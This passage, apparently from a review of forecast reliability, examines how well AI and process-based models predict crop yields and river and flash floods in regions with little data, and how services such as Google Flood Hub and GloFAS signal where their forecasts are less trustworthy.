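| Maize | LPJmL | 34.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Maize | TabICL (AI) | 24.2 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Wheat | Trend or average | 18.3 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Wheat | LPJmL | 23.5 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Wheat | TabDPT (AI) | 15.9 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

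The AI models and the baseline can both predict which districts are productive. The AI models are much worse at predicting which years will be bad, which a food aid agency needs to know. With a correlation of 0.33, TabICL's forecasts explain about 11% of the variation between years in a typical district, and each district's correlation is calculated from only five harvests. In at least a quarter of the countries, TabICL's squared errors for maize were larger than those from always predicting the average yield of the test years.

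The baseline's correlations are negative partly because of how the test works. A good harvest raises the running average, but the next harvest is likely to be worse, so forecast and outcome tend to move in opposite directions.

LPJmL's large errors also come partly from how Kallenberg and colleagues rescaled its output, which gave each district's simulated yields the same average and variance as the reported ones. If simulated and reported yields have a correlation r and the same variance σ², the average squared error is 2(1 − r)σ². Always predicting the average gives an error of σ², so the rescaled forecast does worse whenever r is below 0.5. Forecasting smaller departures from the average would have reduced LPJmL's errors. The comparison also used only one process model, with default farm management and no irrigation, so it is weak evidence against process models in general.

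The best data-driven model had a smaller error than the best traditional method in 72% of countries for maize and 78% for wheat. The median reduction in error was 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of AI, because they compare the best of up to 16 data-driven models with the best of three traditional methods. The best of each group was also chosen after the test, whereas a forecaster has to choose a model before the harvest.

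Forecasts made halfway through the season were only slightly less accurate overall, but for maize, TabICL's correlation across years was typically 0.12 lower, a substantial drop from 0.33.

### Testing on withheld countries

Every model in that comparison had trained on data from the country it was forecasting, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a country without yield data. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Yaw Osei Adjei tested this with 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. Adjei trained nine models on satellite data, some with rainfall as well, first with a random split and then with one country withheld at a time.

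The table compares the results with two simple forecasts, calculated here from the paper's figures for each country. R² is the share of the variation across all five countries that a forecast explains.

| Forecast | Typical error, kg per hectare | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, random split | 1,527 to 1,664 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| The country's own average yield | 1,563 | 0.27 |
| Nine models, country withheld | 1,850 to 1,908 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
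| Average yield of the other four countries | 1,946 | −0.14 |

When fields were split at random between training and testing, five of the nine models did worse than a forecast that gives every field its country's average yield. Much of the models' apparent skill may have come from distinguishing between countries, since yields averaged 3,993 kg per hectare in Rwanda and 1,256 in Nigeria. When a country was withheld from training, the models' errors were only 2% to 5% smaller than those of a forecast that used the other countries' average.

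These scores are somewhat too pessimistic. Adjei trained the models on the logarithm of yield, and converting such a forecast back to kilograms usually gives a value below the mean, which increases the squared error. If yields followed a log-normal distribution, always predicting the average log yield, converted back to kilograms, would give an R² of about −0.06, in the middle of the range for withheld countries. The models also used a single composite satellite image per season, which doesn't show how the crop developed.

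Adjei had few yields from individual fields in Nigeria, so he or she used averages for administrative areas and treated the centre of each area as a field. These poor data don't explain the models' failure, because when Adjei retested three of the models without Nigeria, their R² fell further, to between −0.28 and −0.14.

The most useful local number may be the country's average yield, which official statistics often provide. The study did not test how much satellite data would improve a forecast that already used this average.

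Data from similar countries could also help. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025), a paper on mapping crop types, suggests adding data from neighbouring or similar countries and then adjusting the model with a small local sample. Similarity probably matters more than distance. Kenya and Tanzania have nearly identical yield distributions and were the easiest countries to predict in Adjei's test, while Rwanda, which borders Tanzania, was the hardest.

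A more direct test of a global model would be to train it in the United States or Europe and compare its forecasts with harvests in Africa or South Asia, but recent studies of this kind are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from within the United States, although areas of the Midwest differ much less from one another than Iowa does from Malawi. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model from Google DeepMind that condenses a year of satellite and climate data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square. Yield models using these numbers were competitive when trained on local data, but they transferred less well to other areas than models using ordinary satellite and weather data.

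### Where are the fields?

Both kinds of yield model need to separate crops from other vegetation, and so do drought monitors, many of which don't forecast yields. The Global Agricultural Monitoring system, for example, lets users compare cropland greenness this season with a typical year. This requires no reported yields, but without them users cannot tell how large a drop in greenness means a failed harvest.

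*How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 cropland maps in eight countries. In each country, fewer than 0.5% of pixels were marked as cropland on all 11 maps. This is a strict test because one poor map can rule out a pixel, and the maps define cropland differently. For example, some include fallow land and orchards.

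The researchers also checked each map against 3,386 points that two or more people had labelled identically. The average F1 score across the maps ranged from 0.21 in Mali to 0.71 in Rwanda. Because only about 2% of the points in Mali were cropland, Esri's map was right at 98% of the points there even though it identified none of the cropland.

The following example shows how such errors affect a yield forecast. Suppose maize in a Kenyan district normally yields 2 tonnes per hectare, and a drought reduces this to 0.8. A greenness index falls by 0.15 on the fields but only by 0.03 on the surrounding woodland, where roots reach deeper water. A yield model trained in a country with accurate maps subtracts 8 tonnes per hectare for each unit of decline, so a decline of 0.15 lowers the forecast by 1.2 tonnes. If a share p of the mapped cropland really is cropland, the average decline that the model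 receives is

0.15p + 0.03(1 − p)

Kerner and colleagues measured the accuracy of four maps of Kenya, and the table applies their figures to this invented district. Precision is the share of mapped cropland that is real, and recall is the share of real cropland that the map includes. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of mapped to real cropland area.

| Map | Precision | Recall | Mapped area, % of real area | Forecast, tonnes per hectare |
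|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| GLAD | 68% | 83% | 122% | 1.11 |
| WorldCover | 61% | 34% | 56% | 1.17 |
| ASAP | 48% | 85% | 177% | 1.30 |
| GlobCover (2009) | 18% | 74% | 411% | 1.59 |

An aid programme that acts when the forecast yield falls below 1 tonne per hectare would miss this drought whichever of the four real maps it used. The error in the total harvest can be even larger. With ASAP, multiplying the forecast yield by the mapped area would overstate the harvest almost threefold.

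A model trained locally with the same faulty map would partly correct for the map's errors. With the ASAP map, past droughts of this size would appear as a decline of 0.088 in greenness, so the model would learn to subtract about 13.7 tonnes per unit of lost greenness instead of 8. The risk is therefore greatest when moving a model from a country with good maps to one with poor maps, because the relation between measured greenness and yield changes.

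The effect also varies between countries. Most of the maps gave similar greenness curves over the season in Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia, but the curves differed considerably in Kenya, Mali and Togo.

CY-Bench uses a WorldCereal map that was not among the 11. Kallenberg and colleagues, who developed CY-Bench, tested whether using the same map every year matters. Yearly changes in cropland typically caused only about 2% as much variation in the satellite signal as changes in vegetation did. This supports using a fixed map but does not show that the map has the fields in the right place.

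The omissions can also favour some farmers over others. *Landscape Dynamics (landDX) an open-access spatial-temporal database for the Kenya-Tanzania borderlands* compares a detailed regional map with a widely used global one. The global map left out 455 of the regional map's 1,311 square kilometres of farmland, including many small areas of subsistence farming. A forecast based on the global map could underestimate a drought's effect on subsistence farmers, who have the smallest reserves.

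### When the reported yield is wrong

Yield statistics contain errors, as do river gauge and thermometer readings, but they are based on samples and farmers' answers, and there is no generally accepted way to assess their uncertainty. CY-Bench gives no margin of error for its yields.

Errors in reported yields can make a well-calibrated forecast look overconfident. Suppose a model's forecasts differ from the real yield with a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes per hectare, and its 90% prediction intervals correctly extend 0.33 tonnes either side. If the reported yields have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes, the difference between forecast and report has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 tonnes. With normally distributed errors, the intervals would then contain only 64% of the reported yields, even though they would contain 90% of the real yields.

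Errors in the statistics can also favour the wrong model. For example, if an office fills in a district's missing yield with last year's figure, a forecast that repeats last year's yield will appear perfect there.

Data cleaning can introduce another imbalance. For their comparison of models, Kallenberg and colleagues removed yields far above a district's trend but kept those far below it, because a very low yield may be a real crop failure. This is sensible for a study of food security, but it can also leave in errors, such as misplaced decimal points, that look like crop failures.

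Errors in reported yields are unlikely to be the main reason for the weak results on CY-Bench. For pooled departures from each district's average yield, the highest median correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.16 for maize and 0.18 for wheat. If reporting errors are independent of the real yield, the correlation for a perfect forecast equals the square root of the share of reported variation that is real. About 97% of the reported variation would have to be error to limit a perfect forecast to 0.16, which is hard to believe for a typical country in a dataset that includes much of Europe. Missing information on pests, irrigation and farm management probably explains more of the weakness.

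### Too few harvests to test calibration

A district usually reports one maize yield a year, while a river gauge can supply 365 measurements. CY-Bench's weather and satellite data cover 2003 to 2023, or at most 21 harvests. *Robustly forecasting maize yields in Tanzania based on climatic predictors* (Laudien, Schauberger and colleagues, 2020) had only 11 years of data.

Suppose a service checks its 90% intervals against ten independent harvests. Correct intervals would contain at least nine of the ten outcomes only 74% of the time. Intervals that actually cover only 70% of outcomes would still do so 15% of the time.

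Adding districts helps less than it seems to, because one drought can push yields outside the interval in many of them. If misses in any two of 50 districts have a correlation of 0.5, one year's 50 outcomes provide about as much information on coverage as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2 independent ones. At that rate, collecting the equivalent of 29 independent outcomes, the minimum for a 90% limit with 95% confidence, would take about 15 years, and collecting the 36 required by Han and colleagues' stricter formula would take about 18. Varieties and fertiliser use can change considerably in that time, so the early errors may no longer represent the later ones. Conformal prediction would also have too few independent outcomes.

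Few yield studies report coverage. The models in the CY-Bench comparison give a single value with no interval. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) compares the coverage of its 95% intervals with the target over 54 years, but these are the same years used to fit the model, which makes the test too easy.

Asamoah, Heuvelink and colleagues (2024), in *Random forest machine learning for maize yield and agronomic efficiency prediction*, calculated coverage on held-out data for 3,136 plots from 482 maize trials in Ghana. They do not say whether they kept each trial's plots together when splitting the data, so the training set may have included neighbours of test plots from the same trial. The plots were also part of fertiliser experiments, so they may differ from ordinary farms.

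No study seems to report the coverage of yield intervals in a country or region left out of training. Researchers could run a first test on data from the Ghanaian trials, which span five agro-ecological zones, by withholding one zone at a time.

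## Estimating a model's reliability where nothing can be checked locally

A region without gauges, stations or yield surveys has no test scores of its own. Forecasters can still estimate how far to trust a model there by applying scores from similar places, looking for warning signs in the model's inputs and outputs, using indirect evidence such as satellite images, or collecting a few measurements.

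### Predicting skill from a river's attributes

In a 2024 paper, Google tried to predict where its first river model would work. For each gauge, Google had an F1 score from a model trained without that gauge. It then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from catchment attributes whether the score would be above or below the mean. The forest was right at 73% of gauges outside its training data (equal to its precision and recall, pooled over both classes). For GloFAS, the figure was 71%.

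A coin toss would be right half the time, and always giving the more common answer would do somewhat better unless the two groups were equally large, so the prediction is useful but weak. Some of the errors are unavoidable because luck affects the F1 score at a single gauge. An "above average" river can still have poor forecasts, because the average scores were low.

Predicting which model would do better at a gauge was much harder. Google trained another forest to choose between its own model and GloFAS, but at 70% of the gauges where GloFAS did better, the forest wrongly predicted that Google's model would. A national service could not use these predictions to decide which forecast to follow on a particular river.

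Google also mapped predicted skill for 1.03 million watersheds, about 300 times the number of gauges that had a score for 5-year floods. Those gauges are not a representative sample of the world's rivers. *Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network* (Krabbenhoft, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network favours large rivers that flow all year.

A skill predictor inherits this bias because it can only learn from gauged rivers. For a Sahelian river that dries up every year, the closest matches might be semi-arid rivers in Spain. But Spain has many more rain gauges to correct the rainfall estimates, and a description of terrain and climate leaves out that difference, so the predicted skill would be too high. Adding the distance to the nearest rain gauge as an attribute could help, provided some training rivers were also far from one.

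A skill map also goes out of date when the model changes. The most important attributes for the first version were drainage area, evapotranspiration and elevation. Cohen and colleagues found that version 2 improved more in dry basins, but only where the model had trained on local flow records. A map of the first version's skill could therefore be wrong about where the second version works.

### Distance from the training data

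Another approach is to measure how much a place differs from the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index that requires no local outcomes:

1. Scale each input so that one unit is one standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model.
3. Find the distance d from the new place to the most similar training case.
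4. Divide d by d̄, the average distance between pairs of training cases.

Suppose a river model uses only aridity and slope, with importance weights of 2 and 1. A new river differs from its closest match in the training data by 1.2 standard deviations in aridity and 0.7 in slope. The distance is √[(2 × 1.2)² + (1 × 0.7)²] = 2.5. If the average distance between training rivers is 2.7, the index is 2.5 / 2.7 = 0.93.

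To decide whether 0.93 is too high, the developer calculates the same index for every training river, using its distance to the closest river in a different test group. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values. If the limit is 0.6, the new river lies outside the "area of applicability", where the model's average test error should apply.

They tested the method on an invented quantity that they calculated from climate maps of Europe, so they knew its true value everywhere. In one example, they trained a random forest on data from 50 places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation (repeated tests on withheld data), 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. Across 972 such simulations, the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area agreed closely on average.

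These conditions were favourable because the invented quantity depended only on inputs that the model received. A river with an unrecorded dam can have an index near zero and still behave differently from its closest match. An index above the limit means that the test error is no guide to the forecast's accuracy, though the model may still predict well.

The area of applicability also depends on whether developers put inputs on a linear or logarithmic scale. Catchments in Google's 2024 dataset ranged from about 2 km² to 4.7 million km². The difference between 50 and 5,000 km² is 0.1% of that range on a linear scale, but almost a third of it on a logarithmic scale. Switching scales would hardly change a random forest's predictions, but it could move many rivers into or out of the area of applicability.

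Another weakness of the dissimilarity index is that one isolated training case counts as much as a dense group. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) instead count the training cases within the dissimilarity limit. They used both measures to estimate the error across a simulated map of Europe and compared the estimates with the true error. With randomly placed training points, R² was 0.57 for the index and 0.74 for the count. With clustered points, it was 0.40 and 0.71. When they mapped plant species in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training cases.

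*Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) reports that describing river basins with satellite-derived data generally improved predictions for basins left out of training, but that this advantage disappeared when the training data lacked an entire type of basin.

An index calculated from terrain and climate is only a partial measure of a flood forecast's reliability. It is the same every day, so it can't be used to identify when a familiar river receives an unprecedented storm. It also concerns average error rather than calibration.

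### Should tests withhold random sites or whole regions?

The area of applicability depends on which data the developer withholds for testing. In another example, Meyer and Pebesma trained a model on 500 points in 50 clusters. Withholding random points gave an estimated error of 0.021, and withholding whole clusters gave 0.039. The true errors in the corresponding areas of applicability were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was nearly right for its own area. But the area for the random test was much smaller.

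Researchers who map forests and soils have argued for years about which estimate of a model's reliability to publish. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. R² was 0.53 when they withheld random square-kilometre cells for testing, but 0.14 when they withheld whole clusters of cells. In the cluster test, the typical error was only about 5% smaller than that from always predicting the average.

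R² then fell to about 0.15 when the training data excluded everything within 50 km of each test cell, and almost to zero when the excluded distance was more than 100 km. A model that received only each cell's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental data had apparently helped the first model mainly by indicating where a cell was, so that it could copy the biomass of nearby forest.

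Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that withholding regions exaggerates the error. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth and trained models on 500 cells at a time. They then estimated each model's error by withholding random cells or whole regions, and compared the estimates with the actual error over the whole map. When the training cells were spread evenly or at random, withholding random cells gave nearly the right error, while withholding regions overestimated it. Withholding regions tests a model only far from its training data, whereas most of an evenly sampled map is close to a training cell.

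Wadoux and colleagues also found that testing on randomly withheld data overestimated accuracy when the training data were clustered. Their defence of random tests therefore doesn't extend to global forecasts, because river gauges and weather stations are heavily clustered. They are right, however, that a regional test does not estimate the average accuracy of a whole map.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, argue that a test should resemble the way people will use the model. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, apply this by choosing test groups so that the distances between test and training points match those between mapped locations and training points. When they repeated the Amazon experiment, this method gave reliable estimates for random, uneven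 and clustered samples, but it overestimated the model's performance when the model had to predict an entirely new area.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How good are forecasts for an ungauged river among gauged ones? | Withhold random gauges |
| How good are they in a country or climate without gauges? | Withhold whole countries or climate zones |
| How good are they on average over the whole map? | Withhold gauges at distances that match the map's |
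| How good are they on average, with a valid margin of error? | Measure at new sites chosen at random |

The regional test is the most relevant one for an under-observed region, but it provides few independent cases. Google's continental test had six groups, regardless of how many gauges each contained, and a new region could be harder to forecast than any of the six.

Much of hydrology still tests models on sites withheld at random. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026), which compares models on three continents, withholds 10% of catchments and treats them as ungauged. In two of its three datasets, it draws them at random within groups of similar climate or terrain, so every type of catchment remains in the training data. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) splits 480 gauges at random into two halves and predicts each half with a model trained on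 the other. The median R² was 0.545 but the mean was 0.202, which suggests forecasts failed badly at a minority of gauges even in this relatively easy test.

### Ensemble spread as a warning sign

Disagreement within an ensemble can be calculated anywhere with little compute. Wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but close agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right, because models trained on the same gauges can make the same mistake.

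The spread between the predictions of a random forest's trees can be a poor guide to its error far from the training data. Each tree predicts an average of training cases and keeps predicting the same value beyond their range, so the spread stays about constant while the true error can keep growing. In the European example with 50 training places, the spread of 500 trees had a different geographical pattern from the true error, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with that error.

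The number of models also matters. Google averaged three networks when it tested its first river model. If the predictions of such networks are normally distributed, the standard deviation of three of them falls between 0.23 and 1.73 times the value that a very large number of networks would give in 90% of cases. An estimate that varies this much can't show which of two rivers has the less certain forecast.

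Disagreement between models built differently by different groups is probably more informative. Ploton and colleagues began with two well-known maps of tropical forest carbon. Both had good test scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, so at least one had to be badly wrong there. A large difference between Google's river forecast and GloFAS could be a similar warning, although both use ECMWF weather data and so may share the same rainfall error.

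A developer can check whether spread is a useful signal by withholding whole regions, sorting the withheld rivers by spread and seeing whether the errors rise with it.

### Indirect observations

Satellites and news reports provide some local evidence about floods, but each covers only part of what a forecast predicts.

Satellite radar altimeters measure the height of a river's surface each time they pass over, typically every ten days to a month. Converting height into flow requires measurements of both at the same place. Without them, a forecaster can check whether predicted flow and measured height rise and fall together, but a model that always predicts half the real flow would pass this check.

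Images of flooded land have a similar timing problem. The radar satellite that Google uses to check its model returns every 12 days, so it has a 25% chance of catching a flood that lasts three days. If a model correctly predicts eight such floods, the images will confirm about two. The other six would be easy to mistake for false alarms.

Damage reports miss some floods. Suppose floods follow 70% of a model's 70% forecasts, but newspapers report only half of all floods. An analyst who relies on the newspapers will find floods after 35% of the forecasts and conclude that the model is badly overconfident. The share of reported floods that had a warning is more trustworthy, but it may be too high if newspapers mostly cover large floods and large floods are easier to predict.

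Meyer and Pebesma suggest using independent data at a coarser scale when local data are missing. Forecasters can check the predicted combined flow of many ungauged tributaries against one gauge far downstream, or the sum of district crop forecasts against a national harvest total. Errors can cancel in both cases. If two tributaries have equal flow, and one forecast is 30% too high and the other 30% too low, the forecast of their combined flow will still match the gauge.

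### How many new measurements are enough?

Local measurements are the only direct test of a model's reliability, and the result depends on where people take them. If a ministry installs gauges only at the ten most accessible bridges, the results may not represent the rest of the region. Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every site has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The average error at the sampled sites, weighted if some had a higher chance than others, is then a fair estimate for the whole region, with a valid margin of error. The sample can include sites close to the training data.

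To test calibration, the ministry could count how many outcomes fall outside the forecast's 90% prediction intervals. To decide whether the real coverage is 90% or only 70%, it would reject the intervals if that count reaches a set limit. The table is calculated from the binomial distribution and assumes independent events.

| Events | Reject if this many fall outside | Chance of rejecting correct 90% intervals | Chance of accepting 70% intervals |
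|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 38% |
| 25 | 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 41 | 8 | 5% | 5% |

About 25 events are therefore enough to keep the chance of each kind of mistake at or below 10%. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Telling 90% coverage from 80% with the same confidence would require roughly 80 events.

The ministry can often finish sooner if it checks after every event. An outcome outside the interval is three times as likely under 70% coverage as under 90% (30% against 10%), while an outcome inside is only 0.78 times as likely (70% against 90%). The ministry multiplies these ratios as events occur, rejecting the interval if the product reaches 9 and accepting it if the product falls to 1/9. With roughly the same 10% risk of each mistake, this takes about 15 events on average if coverage is 90% and about 11 if it is 70%. The ministry would accept the interval if the first nine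 outcomes all fell inside it, and reject it if the first two fell outside.

If the forecast is for the year's highest flow, ten gauges with independent outcomes could supply 25 events in three flood seasons. If misses at any two gauges have a correlation of 0.3, the ten gauges provide only as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, and the test takes just over nine years.

Testing forecasts of ordinary flows would be faster, but prediction intervals that are reliable for ordinary flows can still be too narrow for floods. A compromise is to test forecasts of a water level that the river passes several times each season.

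## How forecast services mark less reliable places

An estimate of local reliability is useful only if it reaches the people who act on the forecast. Services can pass it on through a reliability signal, meaning anything they show or send to tell users that a forecast is less trustworthy in a given place. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a village or release aid money needs to know how much less to trust a specific forecast for a specific river, but most signals in use don't show this.

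### Google's yes-or-no flag

Google's flood data feed, which governments and aid organisations can connect to their own software, has a field called "qualityVerified" for every gauge. Google's *REST Resource* page advises users to be cautious when the field is false, but does not state which test a model has to pass, against what observations or with what score.

The field is also true where Google has no model. A second field, "hasModel", identifies those cases, but the two fields still leave one ambiguity.

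| Situation at the gauge | hasModel | qualityVerified |
|---|---|---|
| Google checked the model and it passed | true | true |
| Google checked the model and it failed | true | false |
| Google could not check the model | true | false |
| No model exists | false | true |

Suppose a ministry downloads the records of 100 gauges, of which 40 have a verified model, 35 have an unverified model and 25 have no model. A program that selects gauges by "qualityVerified" alone will return 65 gauges, the 40 with a verified model and the 25 with no model, so more than a third of the gauges it returns will have no forecast.

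The identical entries in the second and third rows are a bigger problem. A failed check is evidence against the forecast, so a user should probably ignore that forecast. Where no check was possible, the forecast may be good or bad, and a few local measurements could help show which.

Other documentation mostly attributes the flag to missing data. Matias (2024), in *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*, explains that Flood Hub's main map showed only points where Google could verify the model against reliable streamflow sensors. *Google Flood Hub*, a guide by volunteers at the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, likewise describes the other points as lacking the data that Google requires for an evaluation. But Google's description of virtual gauges also covers forecasts that it checked and found inadequate, so the flag doesn't show whether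 a particular river's forecasts failed the check or couldn't be checked.

A value of true may also be ambiguous. If the flag covers places that Google checked only against satellite images or a similar location nearby, those places get the same value as a river with decades of measured flow.

By default, Flood Hub hides lower-confidence points until the user switches them on. Bellingcat illustrates this with the Cuanza River in Angola. According to Google's *Method* page for flood status searches, the feed also leaves out unverified gauges unless the user asks for them. These defaults protect casual users, but a river missing from the results could have an unverified forecast or no forecast point at all.

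A program that already has a gauge's ID can also retrieve an unverified forecast without the flag or the advice to be cautious. Google's *Method* page for gauge forecasts shows that each forecast record contains a value and the period it refers to, but no flag, prediction interval or probability.

Even a correct flag would be crude, because one value covers every lead time and flood size. A model that predicts tomorrow's ordinary flow well may be poor at predicting a 10-year flood a week ahead.

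Google's general descriptions are less cautious than the flag. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* promises "reliable forecasts even in regions that previously lacked data" and gives a single coverage figure that doesn't separate verified from unverified points. Google's *How Flood forecasts models work*, a short help page for the public, describes the models but not where they work less well.

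### A lead time for each river

GloFAS, ECMWF's global flood system, has a graded signal. Its forecast skill layer gives each river point a number of days, up to 30. Harrigan, Zsoter and colleagues (2023), in *Daily ensemble river discharge reforecasts and real-time forecasts*, describe how they calculated it from 20 years of past forecasts at 5,997 points. The score compares the forecast's CRPS with that of a simple reference:

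skill = 1 − CRPS of the forecast / CRPS of the reference

The layer shows the longest lead time at which the skill score exceeds 0.5, which means the forecast's error is less than half that of a reference forecast. For shorter lead times, the reference is the flow on the day before the forecast, carried forward unchanged, and for longer ones it is the usual range of flows at that time of year.

This is more informative than a flag and shows where forecasts are weak. Harrigan and colleagues found that five-day forecasts did worse than the reference in a cluster of rivers in the Congo basin. At longer lead times, forecasts had no skill or negative skill in parts of tropical Africa, the west coast of South America and the far north.

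The cutoff hides some detail, however. A river with a score of 0.49 at every lead time would get zero days, while one with 0.51 throughout would get 30. Users can see the full curve by clicking on a point.

#### Scored against its own reconstruction

Harrigan and colleagues scored the forecasts against GloFAS-ERA5 rather than river gauges. GloFAS-ERA5 is a reconstruction of past river flow that GloFAS's own hydrological model produces from ERA5 weather data. The forecasts also started from this reconstruction, so an error in it affects both the forecast and the river flow used to score it.

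Suppose a river rises from 600 to 1,000 m³/s in five days, but the reconstruction shows only half the flow, rising from 300 to 500 m³/s. GloFAS forecasts 480 m³/s. When a forecast is a single value, its CRPS is the absolute error.

| Scored against | Error of the forecast | Error of the unchanged earlier flow | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloFAS's reconstruction | 20 | 200 | 0.90 |
| A river gauge | 520 | 400 | −0.30 |

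The layer would show this forecast as excellent, although anyone who measured the river's flow and assumed it would not change would have made a better forecast.

The number of days therefore measures how long GloFAS can predict its own simulated river before errors in the weather forecast become too large. Harrigan and colleagues chose this measure for good reasons. It gives a complete world map and separates the effect of the weather forecast from systematic errors in the river model. They also warn that the reconstruction performs poorly in some areas and that its performance is unknown in large parts of the world.

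But users could easily read the layer's number as a measure of how much to trust a forecast. By this score, five-day forecasts were slightly more skilful in the tropics than in the middle latitudes, with medians of 0.73 and 0.70. The layer gives seven days for the Rhine at Lobith, on the Dutch border, one of the best-measured rivers in Europe. The median score across all points falls to 0.5 only around day 14, so a typical point would get about twice as many days as the Rhine.

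A low score is also ambiguous, because some northern rivers change so slowly that the earlier flow is already a good forecast and hard to beat. In northern Russia and Scandinavia, GloFAS did worse than the earlier-flow reference ten days ahead but better than the seasonal reference at 15 days.

GloFAS takes its flood levels from the same reconstruction of river flow, so a constant bias cancels out when it issues a flood warning, but errors in timing remain. An earlier comparison with 1,801 gauges found a median correlation of 0.61 between reconstructed and measured flow, so the reconstruction explained about 37% of the variation at a typical gauge.

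Those 1,801 gauges are among the 5,997 points, so about 70% of the points had no gauge comparison, but the layer rates all the points on the same scale. A simple improvement would be to show the gauge result where one exists and "not compared with a gauge" elsewhere.

The calculation applies to GloFAS versions 2.1 and 2.2, and later versions may score forecasts differently. The European Environment Agency's *GloFAS forecast skill product* (2021) lists the layer as operational, but only as of January 2021.

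### Leaving places off the map

A service can also withhold a forecast where it doesn't trust the model. Google does this with its urban flash flood model, which estimates the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours in each 20 by 20 km square.

Google trained the model on Groundsource, the dataset of past floods that Gemini extracted from news reports. The system collects articles in 80 languages and translates them into English (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026, *Introducing Groundsource*). Gemini then separates reports of real floods from warnings and policy debates, turns phrases such as "last Tuesday" into dates, and identifies the places affected. In manual checks, 60% of the extracted floods had both the right place and the right time. Google considered 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example by having the right district or a date within a day of the reported peak.

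Google's urban flash flood model covers a square only if it has more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or roughly 40,000 people in total. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* attributes this rule to limitations in the dataset of news reports. These reports are densest in cities.

The population density cutoff can exclude sizeable towns. If a square contains a market town of 30,000 people surrounded by almost empty grazing land, its average density is 75 people per square kilometre and the town gets no forecast. A square of farming villages with 60,000 people would qualify even if no journalist had ever reported a flood there. Population density is therefore only a rough substitute for the amount of news data, especially since the cutoff is the same in countries with many newspapers and countries with few.

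Withholding a forecast prevents people from relying on a bad one, but people in places without forecasts may take the lack of a warning to mean they are safe. Google publishes coverage maps that show whether a place without a warning is covered, and it plans to extend the model to more rural areas.

Within the covered area, users learn little about local reliability. Google's *Method* page for flash floods lists two kinds of area, those where a flood is "likely" and those where it is "highly likely". The feed doesn't give a probability for either term or have a field for how well the model works in a given country.

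Google has some data on how its flash flood model's reliability varies by country. In *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) mapped the model's precision using Groundsource and its recall using GDACS, a UN and European Commission database of high-impact disasters. They report that results in much of South America and South East Asia match those in the richest countries. For comparison, they converted the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings to the same squares and 24-hour periods as the model's forecasts, and estimated that the warnings had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%.

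Google left countries with fewer than ten GDACS floods off its recall map and acknowledges that the model's accuracy is difficult to estimate in many African countries. The model issues forecasts based on population density, so a city can receive them even in a country where Google could not measure recall. Ten floods is also a low minimum, because if the model really catches 40% of floods, a test on ten of them will give a recall from 20% to 60% about nine times in ten.

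Unreported floods also make precision hard to compare between countries. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms had been real floods. The correction each country needs depends on how fully its press reports floods, so low precision in Chad, for instance, could come from poor forecasts or sparse reporting.

### Weather and crop products

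It is less clear whether AI weather products and crop monitors do anything to mark the places where they are unreliable, but their developers have information they could use to do so.

An AI weather ensemble shows how much its members differ, but they can all share an error learned from the ERA5 reanalysis. A weather service could add a map beside the forecast showing ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in ERA5 and the distance to the nearest station that reports regularly.

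For a harvest forecast, a crop monitor could show how many cropland maps agree that the land is farmed. If only three of 11 maps classify a district's land as cropland, users would know that the greenness signal may come partly from woodland. The monitor could also state whether the yield model's training data included any harvests from that country, since Adjei's models transferred poorly to new countries.

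### Wider intervals and referral

A prediction interval is closer to what the user needs to know because it is in the same units as the forecast. In the official American river forecasts described in NOAA's *How to Interpret Short Term HEFS Forecasts*, shaded bands show the spread of simulated river levels, with the middle 20% in the darkest band. A table gives the chance that the river will reach each flood level at some point in the forecast period, such as a 40% chance of minor flooding within ten days.

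The table is necessary because the bands can make a flood look less likely than it is. Suppose 20 of 50 simulations reach the flood level, but at different times, so that no more than ten are above it in any hour. The bands would show a chance of at most 20%, but the chance of a flood at some point is 40%.

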